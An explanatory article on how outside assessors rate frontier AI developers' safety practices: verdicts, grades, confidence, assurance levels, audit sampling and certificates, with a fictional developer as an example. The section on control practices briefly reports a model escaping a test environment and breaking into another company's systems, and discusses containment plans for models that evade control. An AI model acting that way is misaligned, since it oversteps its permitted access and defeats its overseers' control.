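# How Outside Assessors Rate AI Developers' Safety Practices: Verdicts, Grades, Confidence Levels and Recommendations

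## What does an outside assessor of an AI developer rate?

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each largely decides for itself how to keep those models from contributing to severe harm, such as a biological attack, a large-scale cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. An outside assessor is an independent organisation that examines how such a company (a developer) manages these risks and reports what it finds. Some assessors work directly with developers, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. SaferAI, a research organisation, scores developers on what they publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also lists the large accounting firms and law firms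 as candidates for the work.

Assessors have no standard form for reporting their findings. They may give a yes-or-no verdict, a percentage score, a level of confidence, a description of how thoroughly they looked, or a list of recommended fixes. Readers who mistake one of these for another can be badly misinformed.

### What developers write down

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy for keeping severe risks from its models at an acceptable level. In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that has it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one such capability threshold at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background. Each thing a developer promises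 in its framework is a commitment. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on release, nine contain capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions under which the developer would stop developing a model. A developer may have more than one such document, so an assessor has to name the one it checked the developer against. OpenAI (2026), for example, now publishes a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules.

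Safety cases are narrower, since each concerns one system in one setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Each safety case has a main claim, for example that a model cannot give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, along with the evidence, the assumptions and the steps that connect them to the claim. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the argument in a safety case for advanced AI is usually that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. An assessor needs different evidence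 for each argument. For example, capability tests help to establish whether a model could do harm, but they give little reason to believe that a capable model would refrain.

A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of the risk from its models. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it committed to publishing such a report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the intended contents: factual information, threat models (accounts of how harm could come about), evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewer. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)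 has sections on how to select external reviewers of these reports, what access to give them and what their reviews should contain. Shortly before these rules were introduced, METR had reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count that review among the first audits at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

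### Why public information is not enough

Developers write all of these documents about themselves. As a result, according to Homewood and colleagues, the people who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it, but almost nobody else does, including customers, governments, rival developers and often the company's own board.

Testing the public product is of limited help. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They write that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough information to judge whether the result holds more generally or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because details of how a model could help build a weapon might be useful to someone trying to build one. Other gaps arise because a developer can use a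 powerful model internally for some time without offering it to anyone outside.

Stelling and colleagues ran into this limit when they scored the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI. They took each framework at face value, and they acknowledge that this may underrate a developer with strong internal practices but little documentation, or overrate one that follows through poorly on detailed promises. Their example of the second is xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could catch that lapse because xAI had promised to publish the results. A commitment to finish a test before release, or to restrict which employees can copy a model, leaves no such public trace, so checking it requires seeing internal records and talking to staff.

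The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment. In confirmation, the assessor checks how the developer ran its own assessments and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. In robustness, the assessor tests safety claims with its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. Supplementation mostly contributes to the developer's internal work, so ratings come mainly from confirmation and robustness assessments.

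### Compliance, adequacy and the level of risk

An outside assessor can rate a developer's compliance, the adequacy of its practices, or the level of risk from its models. Compliance means that the developer does what its framework, a standard or a law says. Adequacy means that what the developer does is enough to keep the risk acceptable. The level of risk is how likely the developer's models are to contribute to severe harm, and how bad that harm would be.

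A developer can comply fully with a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer might set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it, or might keep a promise to hire outside auditors by hiring ones who lack the necessary expertise or independence. Loose wording also makes compliance easier. Homewood and colleagues point to a clause in Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company complies with that clause whether or not it consults anyone. They suggest stating the conditions that would trigger a consultation. Until developers write their commitments that way, a perfect compliance record may provide little information about safety.

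Judging adequacy is harder, because the assessor needs a limit on acceptable risk, and most developers have not set one. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that the developer is willing to accept. Some thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Without a clear limit from the developer, assessors must set their own, so two competent assessors could agree on every fact about a developer and still disagree about whether its practice is adequate. Homewood and colleagues also note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Under such a definition, a safeguard once rated inadequate could later be rated adequate only because a competitor had released something worse.

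The level of risk a developer poses does not depend only on whether it keeps its commitments. A developer whose models are far from any dangerous capability could break half its commitments and endanger very few people, while one with more capable models could keep every commitment and still pose a substantial risk, if the best safeguards anyone knows how to build are not very good. Both METR's review of the sabotage report and the specimen audit conclusion offered by Brundage and colleagues concern the level of risk. In the specimen, the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low, but a reader could not infer from this whether the company had kept to its framework.

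Assessors can also easily stretch conclusions about risk beyond what they examined. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company from a part of it. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues propose making the company the main unit of analysis and examining its governance and computing hardware as well as its models. That is sensible, but it requires far more access than most developers have so far granted.

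### Four quantities and five formats

An assessor's rating of compliance may express how good the practice is, how sure the assessor is, how deeply it looked, or what should happen next. Assessors use five rating formats to express these things. Two of the formats, the verdict and the grade, express how good the practice is, but a grade has more than the two possible values of a verdict.

| What the rating expresses | Rating format | What an assessor might write |
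|---|---|---|
| How good the practice is | Verdict | "The developer complied with its framework." |
| How good the practice is | Grade | "Partially compliant", or a percentage |
| How sure the assessor is | Confidence statement | "We are 90% confident that the developer tested this model before release." |
| How deeply the assessor looked | Assurance level | "Limited assurance, from documents and interviews." |
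| What should happen next | Recommendation | "Give the testing team a veto over release dates." |

These quantities vary independently. An assessor can examine a practice in depth and find it poor; Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor could reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are bad. An assessor can also look briefly and be almost certain, if two dated records show that a release came before the test that should have preceded it. Or it can spend months on a question and remain unsure because the staff it interviews contradict one another.

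In section 3.3 of their paper, Homewood and colleagues name three alternative scales for directly grading each commitment in a framework: pass or fail; degree of compliance, such as "compliant", "partially-compliant" and "noncompliant"; and degree of confidence that the company is compliant, from "not at all confident" to "fully confident". They add that the confidence scale is not commonly used. The first two scales describe the developer, while the third describes the assessor's knowledge. This difference matters most at the bottom of the confidence scale. "Not at all confident" that a developer kept a commitment could mean that the assessor found proof of a breach or that nobody showed it any evidence, and those two situations call for very different responses.

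Brundage and colleagues combine depth and confidence. They define an assurance level by how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, but the levels they propose differ in the audit's length, access and methods, which are measures of depth. Greater depth usually raises confidence, so the definition works well enough for an audit as a whole. It works less well for individual claims, since a single audit can settle one question beyond doubt and leave another open. It is clearer to use the assurance level for the depth of the examination and a separate confidence statement for how sure the assessor is of a particular claim.

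### The parts of an audit report

An assessor need not choose only one format. Brundage and colleagues propose, in section 5.8 of their paper, a report with six parts:

- **Scope:** the risks that the auditor examined, and any exclusions with the reason for them, such as lack of resources or a refusal of access.
- **Assurance level:** an explicit statement of the level at which the auditor offers its conclusions.
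- **Conclusions:** the auditor's overall findings, with any reservations.
- **Reasoning:** the grounds for each conclusion, in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could reproduce the key steps.
- **Recommendations:** how to remedy the problems that the auditor found.
- **Documentation:** detailed records of the analysis, where the auditor can provide them without exposing confidential information or spoiling the evaluation.

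A verdict or grade would go under the conclusions heading. Confidence has no heading of its own, and readers are meant to infer it from the assurance level, which follows from the merged definition.

Under the proposal, only the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full six-part report. The public gets a standardised summary of scope, assurance level and conclusions, which may not include the auditor's reasons or recommendations. The summary may also reflect somewhat better practices than the auditor first found, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work with developers and let them fix problems before publication. That is good for safety, but it makes the published conclusion a poor guide to how the company behaves when no audit is under way.

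### A fictional developer: Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented company whose case is simple enough to put into any of the five formats. Its safety framework contains 20 commitments. It asks an outside assessor to review its compliance, and the assessor spends six weeks reading documents and interviewing staff. The findings follow.

| Finding | Commitments | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 12 | Documents or interviews support Larkfield's account |
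| Kept | 4 | Larkfield's written statement is the only evidence |
| Partly kept | 3 | Documents and interviews |
| Broken | 1 | Larkfield released a model before a required safeguard test was finished |

The assessor can therefore report 16 commitments kept, 3 partly kept and 1 broken. The evidence for the 16 is uneven and includes 4 signed statements from management, which auditors call written representations. Homewood and colleagues place these in the same tier of evidence as organisation charts and press releases, a tier that on its own gives limited assurance of actual compliance. The 4 statements may all be true, but the assessor has found no evidence that would have been different if they were false.

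Even the other 12 rely on evidence with known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum observes that documents show how a developer intended a safeguard to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. Interviews can correct for this, but employees sometimes hold back because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Larkfield's assessor did not test the models or inspect system logs.

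The broken commitment is the clearest finding in the review, but it concerns only compliance. Larkfield broke its promise whatever the safeguard test later showed. The model might have been safe to release all along, or people might have been using a model whose safeguard did not work. The assessor also did not ask whether meeting all 20 commitments in full would be enough to hold the risk at an acceptable level.

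Even the figure of 16 depends on the assessor's choice to accept the developer's word as proof for 4 commitments. An assessor that did not accept it would report 12 commitments kept, 4 unverified, 3 partly kept and 1 broken from the same facts.

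## When is a yes-or-no verdict enough?

A verdict states only whether the developer complied. Few commitments in safety frameworks are specific enough to be judged this way until someone defines what counts as compliance. One example from Homewood and colleagues is a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". A developer that sent the report to one friendly professor has arguably kept this promise, but an assessor who expected a proper review could just as reasonably mark it broken.

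### From a commitment to a list of controls

The usual method comes from finance and the technology industry, and Homewood and colleagues adapt it to safety frameworks. The developer, or a firm it hires, takes a commitment and writes down its objective, meaning the outcome that must hold for the developer to have kept the commitment. It then lists the controls that should bring this outcome about, and puts in place any that are missing. During the review, the assessor tests a random selection of the controls under each objective. In their mock example, the objective is that the safety case stays accurate after the developer deploys the model. It has five controls, each of which gets a yes or a no:

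- Two named team members monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model every quarter.
- Staff hold a meeting about the safety case after each release.

Employees can follow a list like this more easily than a vague promise, so compliance may improve. A "no" against one control also shows the developer what to fix. Many industries already use control frameworks, so developers can draw on existing standards and expertise. However, Homewood and colleagues note that controls can be expensive, especially if the developer pays a professional services firm to write them, and that the developer may have to revise them before the next review. Rigid controls can also slow the developer's response to a new risk. The method suits only a fairly deep review, because an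 assessor who sees only organisation charts and public statements cannot check most controls.

A developer can earn all five ticks without meeting the objective. If the two monitors had no time for monitoring and the meetings lasted only five minutes, the safety case would go out of date even with every control in place. The assessor also needs a rule for combining several marks into one verdict. The simplest rule is that every item must pass, which is clear but becomes harder to meet as the list grows. A developer with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent items has only about a 36% chance of passing them all (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

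### How many occasions to check

The same arithmetic can favour the developer when the assessor relies on a sample. One look is enough to confirm that an escalation protocol exists, but some controls have to operate hundreds of times a year. Suppose a developer requires a second employee to approve every request to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the approval is missing for 5% of requests. Each request the assessor picks at random has a 95% chance of having been approved, so the chance that a sample of *n* shows no failure is 0.95^*n*. An assessor who checks 20 requests therefore has about a 36% chance of finding every approval in place and recording a "yes" for a control that fails 5% of the time.

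To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the assessor needs the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is no more than 0.05, which is 59. Rarer failures require much larger samples:

| True failure rate | Chance that a sample of 20 shows no failure | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

These figures assume that the control operates a very large number of times. If the developer had received only 100 requests and 5 lacked approval, a random sample of 20 would miss all 5 about 32% of the time, and the assessor would need to check 45. A quarterly review happens only four times a year, so the assessor should check all four. The figures also assume random selection, so they don't apply if the developer chooses which records to hand over.

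Whether a 5% failure rate matters depends on the control. Skipping one meeting in twenty may be harmless, but a single unapproved copy of the model weights could be the theft the control is meant to prevent. For a control like that, even a sample of 59 with no failures is weak support for a "yes", and the assessor should try to check every case.

### The certificates developers already hold

Developers advertise credentials that look like yes-or-no verdicts on their safety. Anthropic lists ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports for its commercial products, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists the same three, among others.

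The two ISO certificates cover management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and internal checks for handling a subject. ISO 27001 covers information security and ISO 42001 covers AI. ISO, the international standards body, describes ISO 42001 as suitable for organisations of any size and in any industry that develop, provide or use AI. A hospital that buys an AI scheduling tool can therefore seek the same certificate as a company training one of the world's most capable models. Anthropic (2025) called its certificate from Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. Such validation does not establish how much risk remains.

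A SOC 2 report presents an accountant's examination of a company that provides services to others. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the US Department of Labor's website, describes what the more demanding version, type 2, contains. Management describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls work. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period. The criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and OpenAI lists all but processing integrity for its own examination. Only the company and outsiders who know the system well may use the full report.

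A compliance badge can also cover fewer products than the company's name on it suggests. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of eight enterprise products are in scope for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a related privacy standard. Six are in scope for all three, but ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer-service agents, are in scope for only two.

None of these results is evidence that a model is safe. A company that protects its customers' data could earn an ISO 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report while selling a model that helps people build weapons. ISO 42001 is more relevant because it requires the company to assess the risks of its AI systems, but the certifier examines the company's assessment process and sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The security results matter for one part of safety, because thieves could misuse a stolen model, but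 only if the audit covers the systems that hold the model.

### Major and minor failures

A company can receive a certificate without meeting every requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook certifiers follow, a failure to fulfil a requirement is a "nonconformity". *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity*, a page from European Accreditation, the association of the national bodies that supervise certifiers, defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities concerning the same requirement can count as a major one if they point to a systemic failure. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the client's plan to correct it.

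In a case that European Accreditation dates to 2018, a certifier found that a client's management review left out two topics required by ISO 9001, a quality-management standard. The certifier rated the gap as minor because the client's quality department was dealing with both topics anyway. The client added them to its template, promised to use the new template the next year, and received its certificate. The Dutch accreditation body accepted that the certifier had followed the definitions to the letter, but objected that it had certified a client after showing that the client did not meet every requirement.

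The certifier's decision seems sensible, since a gap in a template is a poor reason to deny a certificate. But most readers of the certificate will never see the judgement that the pass depended on.

### The four opinions of financial auditors

American financial auditors have four possible outcomes. In the best, an unqualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", as the PCAOB's *AS 3101* puts it. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States.) The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the other three, which depend on what went wrong and how far the damage spreads:

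| | The auditor found a departure from accounting rules | The auditor could not get enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important, but the accounts are otherwise fair | Qualified opinion | Qualified opinion |
| The problem undermines the accounts as a whole | Adverse opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion is a pass with a stated exception. An adverse opinion is a fail. A disclaimer means the auditor could not form an opinion. The PCAOB does not let auditors use a disclaimer in place of an adverse opinion, so an auditor who has found serious departures from accounting standards must report them. If the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

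Assessors of AI developers could use that last rule, because developers decide what outsiders see. An assessor who can answer only "yes" or "no" and never saw the relevant logs has to pass or fail the developer without that evidence. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviewers may sometimes have to report that they cannot determine whether a developer met a requirement. With a disclaimer, the assessor reports this about the whole review, and a developer that withheld the evidence could not present the result as a pass.

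SOC 2 auditors use the same vocabulary. *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, calls an unqualified opinion the best outcome for the company being examined. A company can therefore have a SOC 2 report without an unqualified opinion, so a customer who sees only the badge should ask which opinion the auditor gave.

### Why assessors use verdicts

Many decisions that depend on a rating have only two outcomes, such as releasing a model or holding it back. If the assessor gives a grade, someone still has to decide how low a grade would block the release, and that person may be an executive with a launch date to meet. With a verdict, the developer and the assessor can agree on the pass mark before anyone knows the result. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers define in advance which actions they would delay after a bad review, and in which key areas they would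 have to comply before going ahead. Waiting for compliance in every area would create the strongest incentive but would be costly and inflexible, and even the most demanding approach they suggest requires compliance only in key areas.

A yes-or-no verdict is also hard to play down. A developer's press office can turn "partially compliant" into "largely compliant", or call 70% a strong result for a young industry, but "did not comply" is harder to soften. Accounting regulators are concerned enough about this to regulate individual words. The PCAOB tells auditors to introduce an exception with "except" or "exception", and rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. An auditor who fails the accounts as a whole may not add favourable opinions on particular items, because these could overshadow the main conclusion.

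A yes-or-no verdict is enough when the reader has one decision to make and the assessor has answered the question that decision depends on. If a developer's rule is that no model is released before a certain test is complete, the person who approves releases needs to know whether the test is complete, and a grade would add nothing. The same verdict is much less useful to someone who wants to know how safe the developer is, because a developer can comply with a weak rule.

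### Objections and replies

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how badly a developer failed. A developer that missed one deadline and a developer that ignored its framework altogether both get a "no". The assessor can show the difference by publishing the mark for each control underneath the verdict. American regulators did something similar in 2017, when, as the National Law Review reported, they required auditors to tell investors more than the traditional pass-or-fail opinion. Auditors now also describe "critical audit matters", the points that called for especially difficult judgement. But the extra detail helps only people who can see it. Homewood and colleagues observe that technology companies often advertise a certification while sharing the audit report only under a non-disclosure agreement, so everyone else learns only that the company passed.

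A pass mark also puts pressure on the assessor to pass borderline cases. A bare pass and a bare fail may differ by one missing signature, but only the pass lets the developer release its model. According to Homewood and colleagues, auditors also want to keep large clients, and small firms may feel this most because one client can supply much of their income. Concern for their reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, but it is a weak one if nobody can see how they reached their conclusions.

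IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a further claim, from a group of former customers working from a leaked internal spreadsheet, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors. Delve denies the accusations and says that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that its materials were standard templates. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. If the claims are true, the auditors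 are more to blame than the format. Even so, customers who saw only their own clean reports could not have noticed the copying.

Developers would still pressure assessors if they gave grades, arguing over the line between a B and a C, but less would depend on each argument. A better protection is to fix the definitions in advance and have someone check how assessors apply them. European Accreditation does this for certifiers. It rejected one certifier's own definition of a major failure, which required a "crucial impact", and it does not allow certifiers to record nonconformities as "opportunities for improvement".

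The worry that developers will write commitments they cannot fail is harder to answer. One way to do this is to word them loosely, which Homewood and colleagues warn can turn a review into box-ticking. A control framework may add to the problem, because the developer can write easy controls for its easy commitments. Under the strict rule, making more commitments also lowers a developer's chance of a clean pass. If it has a 95% chance of keeping each commitment, a developer with 20 commitments has a 36% chance of a clean pass, and cutting its framework to 5 raises that to 77%.

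Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out any commitment that needs more precise wording. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, and protect them against gaming, instead of merely validating the company's choices. Both proposals would help with vague wording, but neither would stop a developer from deleting a demanding commitment before the review begins. To address that problem, an assessor has to judge whether the commitments are adequate as well as whether the developer meets them, or someone other than the developer has to write the standard.

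### Larkfield's verdict

Under the strict rule, Larkfield's assessor would write, "Larkfield did not comply with its safety framework." Either the release before the safeguard test was complete or the three partly kept commitments would be enough for this verdict. The verdict would be the same if Larkfield had broken all 20 commitments.

Larkfield might instead propose a materiality rule. An error or gap is material if it is large enough to change a reader's decision, and the word has the same meaning in an unqualified audit opinion. Under such a rule, a developer might fail only if it broke more than 5% of its commitments. Larkfield broke 1 of 20, exactly 5%, so it passes as long as the assessor does not count the partly kept commitments as broken. The assessor then writes that Larkfield complied in all material respects.

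That is a bad rule. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider not only an item's size when judging materiality, but also how significant it is to the particular company, how widely the error spreads, and what a reasonable person relying on the accounts would need. Someone relying on Larkfield's framework would probably care more about an untested safeguard than about several late reports. If any breach of a pre-release testing commitment counts as material, Larkfield fails again on the same facts. The assessor therefore has to write the materiality rule, and preferably publish it, before the review begins.

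A certifier would probably rate the early release as a major nonconformity, because it casts doubt on Larkfield's control over its releases, and would withhold a certificate until it had verified a correction. An assessor that borrowed the auditors' wording could write, "Except for the release of one model before a required safeguard test was complete, Larkfield complied with its safety framework in all material respects." Larkfield's written statement is the only evidence for 4 of the commitments. Adding a second exception, for any breaches that better evidence might have revealed, would be more honest than counting those 4 as kept. If Larkfield had refused to show its records for them, the assessor would have to consider a disclaimer.

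The strict verdict and the name of the broken commitment give Larkfield's board most of what it needs to stop the next early release. But a customer choosing between Larkfield and a competitor that also failed couldn't tell from the verdicts which company came closer to keeping its commitments.

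## How are letter grades, scores and maturity levels made?

A grade can help a customer by showing which of two imperfect developers came closer to meeting a standard. To produce a grade, an assessor chooses criteria, collects evidence on each, rates the developer on a scale for each, and combines the ratings into one letter or number. Every step requires judgement, so two assessors can agree on the facts about a developer and still give it different grades.

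The approach goes back to a rubric for safety frameworks that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but its creators did not use it to grade any developer. Stelling and colleagues point out that a criterion such as "robustness" names an important property but does not specify which practices would satisfy it. A developer that got a C for robustness might not know what to change, and another assessor would struggle to check the grade.

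### Scoring the text of a framework

Stelling and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking much smaller questions. They scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, taken from a risk-management scheme that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who make the decisions. Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, the framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, measured, for example, in economic damage for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons.

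The scale has seven steps. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate, 75% for good, 90% for excellent and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. According to Stelling and colleagues, the steps are smaller at the ends because distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers took a weighted average of the criterion scores in each group, then weighted the four groups equally.

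Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The marks are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any developer had written for each criterion, so almost half of the scale lay beyond anything in a published framework. Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it was a third of the way to being safe. The score applies to the framework that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 and has since replaced.

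### A panel of seven experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10).

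The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports and the results of safety benchmarks, which are standard test questions for models. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. They gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer awarded letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The grading sheets described absolute standards so that reviewers would not simply rank the companies against each other, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

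The Institute then turned the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0, with pluses and minuses in between. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain and averaged the six domains to get an overall score. These are the overall results, with three of the six domains:

| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Answered the survey |
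|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | F | No |

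Turning scores back into letters can make a tiny difference look important. A C+ starts at 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in the accompanying text. Google DeepMind also has a C in the tables, although it scored 0.27 less than OpenAI. An F also lowers a score more than the letters suggest, because it is 0.7 points below a D-, while most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart.

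The Institute also chose to weight the domains equally, so the ten Information Sharing indicators together count for a sixth of the overall score, as do the four Existential Safety indicators. If reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain equally, one Existential Safety indicator counts for two and a half times as much as one Information Sharing indicator. Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, a B-. The Institute includes this domain because it regards planning for extreme risks as a pressing need that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Readers who care mainly about present-day harms may want to recalculate the averages without it.

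Some indicators are also questionable measures of safety. One is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A developer could have excellent safeguards and still lose credit for disagreeing with that statement.

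### Six practices for controlling a model

In August 2026 GuideLight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in advanced AI development, graded how well prepared five developers are for a model that tries to escape human control. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six priority practices from its own standard, using only public material. The practices include monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, pausing them after a rise in suspicious behaviour, and bringing in independent checkers. GuideLight also looked for a containment plan, which Inc. Russia describes as a protocol, prepared in advance, that specifies which permissions to revoke, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely.

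OpenAI got the highest mark, 3 out of 5. Assodigitale reports that the company had no formal public plan for future incidents, but had repeatedly paused work, including internal development and training, after past incidents and had described its conditions for resuming. Meta and Anthropic got the lowest marks on publishing a containment plan.

Steven Adler, GuideLight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, connects OpenAI's improved mark for containment to an incident in which one of the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards gave more detail about how it isolates models that misbehave, so the escape helped to raise its mark. This is partly justified, because a record of real pauses is better evidence than a promise to pause. But a developer with no escapes would have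 had no such record to show, so the higher mark doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are less likely to escape.

### Maturity levels

An assessor can also describe each step on a scale as a stage in the development of a practice. Homewood and colleagues do this with a five-level table for capability forecasting, which means predicting what a future model will be able to do. On such a scale, a developer whose researchers occasionally guess would be near the bottom. A developer that records a forecast before every training run would be higher, and one that also checks its old forecasts against the results and corrects its method would be near the top.

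A developer can see from descriptions like these what the next improvement would look like, which it can't see from a B or a 50%. But they describe how well organised a practice is, not whether it keeps anyone safe. A developer could forecast a dangerous capability very accurately and still release the model.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a maturity matrix for AI systems in general that rates process and outcome separately. Its four levels are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. One pair of rows covers how well a system fits into an organisation's existing work. On process, a team is Lagging if it has not considered how people do the task today, and Industry-Leading if it has considered this and won approval for any changes. On outcome, a system is Lagging if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect.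 A team that prepared carefully could therefore still get a low mark for outcome.

Some levels can be hard to tell apart. For process, Intermediate and Industry-Leading both require the team to have won approval. Intermediate differs mainly in adding that there is "some room for improvement", for example by consulting more people. Strict assessors will find room for improvement almost anywhere. The name of the top level could also mislead, since a practice can be the best in its industry and still be poor.

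From the matrix, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings:

1. The assessor did not have adequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system does not meet baseline expectations.
3. Access was adequate and the system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. Access was adequate and the system meets best practice.

This puts the assessor's access and the system's compliance on one scale. An excellent system would get a 1 if its owner withheld the logs, while a system the assessor examined thoroughly and found to be poor would get a 2. A reader who took the ratings as a ranking would prefer the poor system. Giving secretive companies the lowest number does mean they gain nothing by hiding a failure, but a disclaimer like a financial auditor's would achieve this without ranking the system.

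Kim and colleagues tested their method on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private company had already shut down, and a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed 4 people about the first and 7 about the second. In the interviews, one employee blamed the tagging tool on the company's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, and a user of the housing tool wanted information about its effects on people but had no way to get it.

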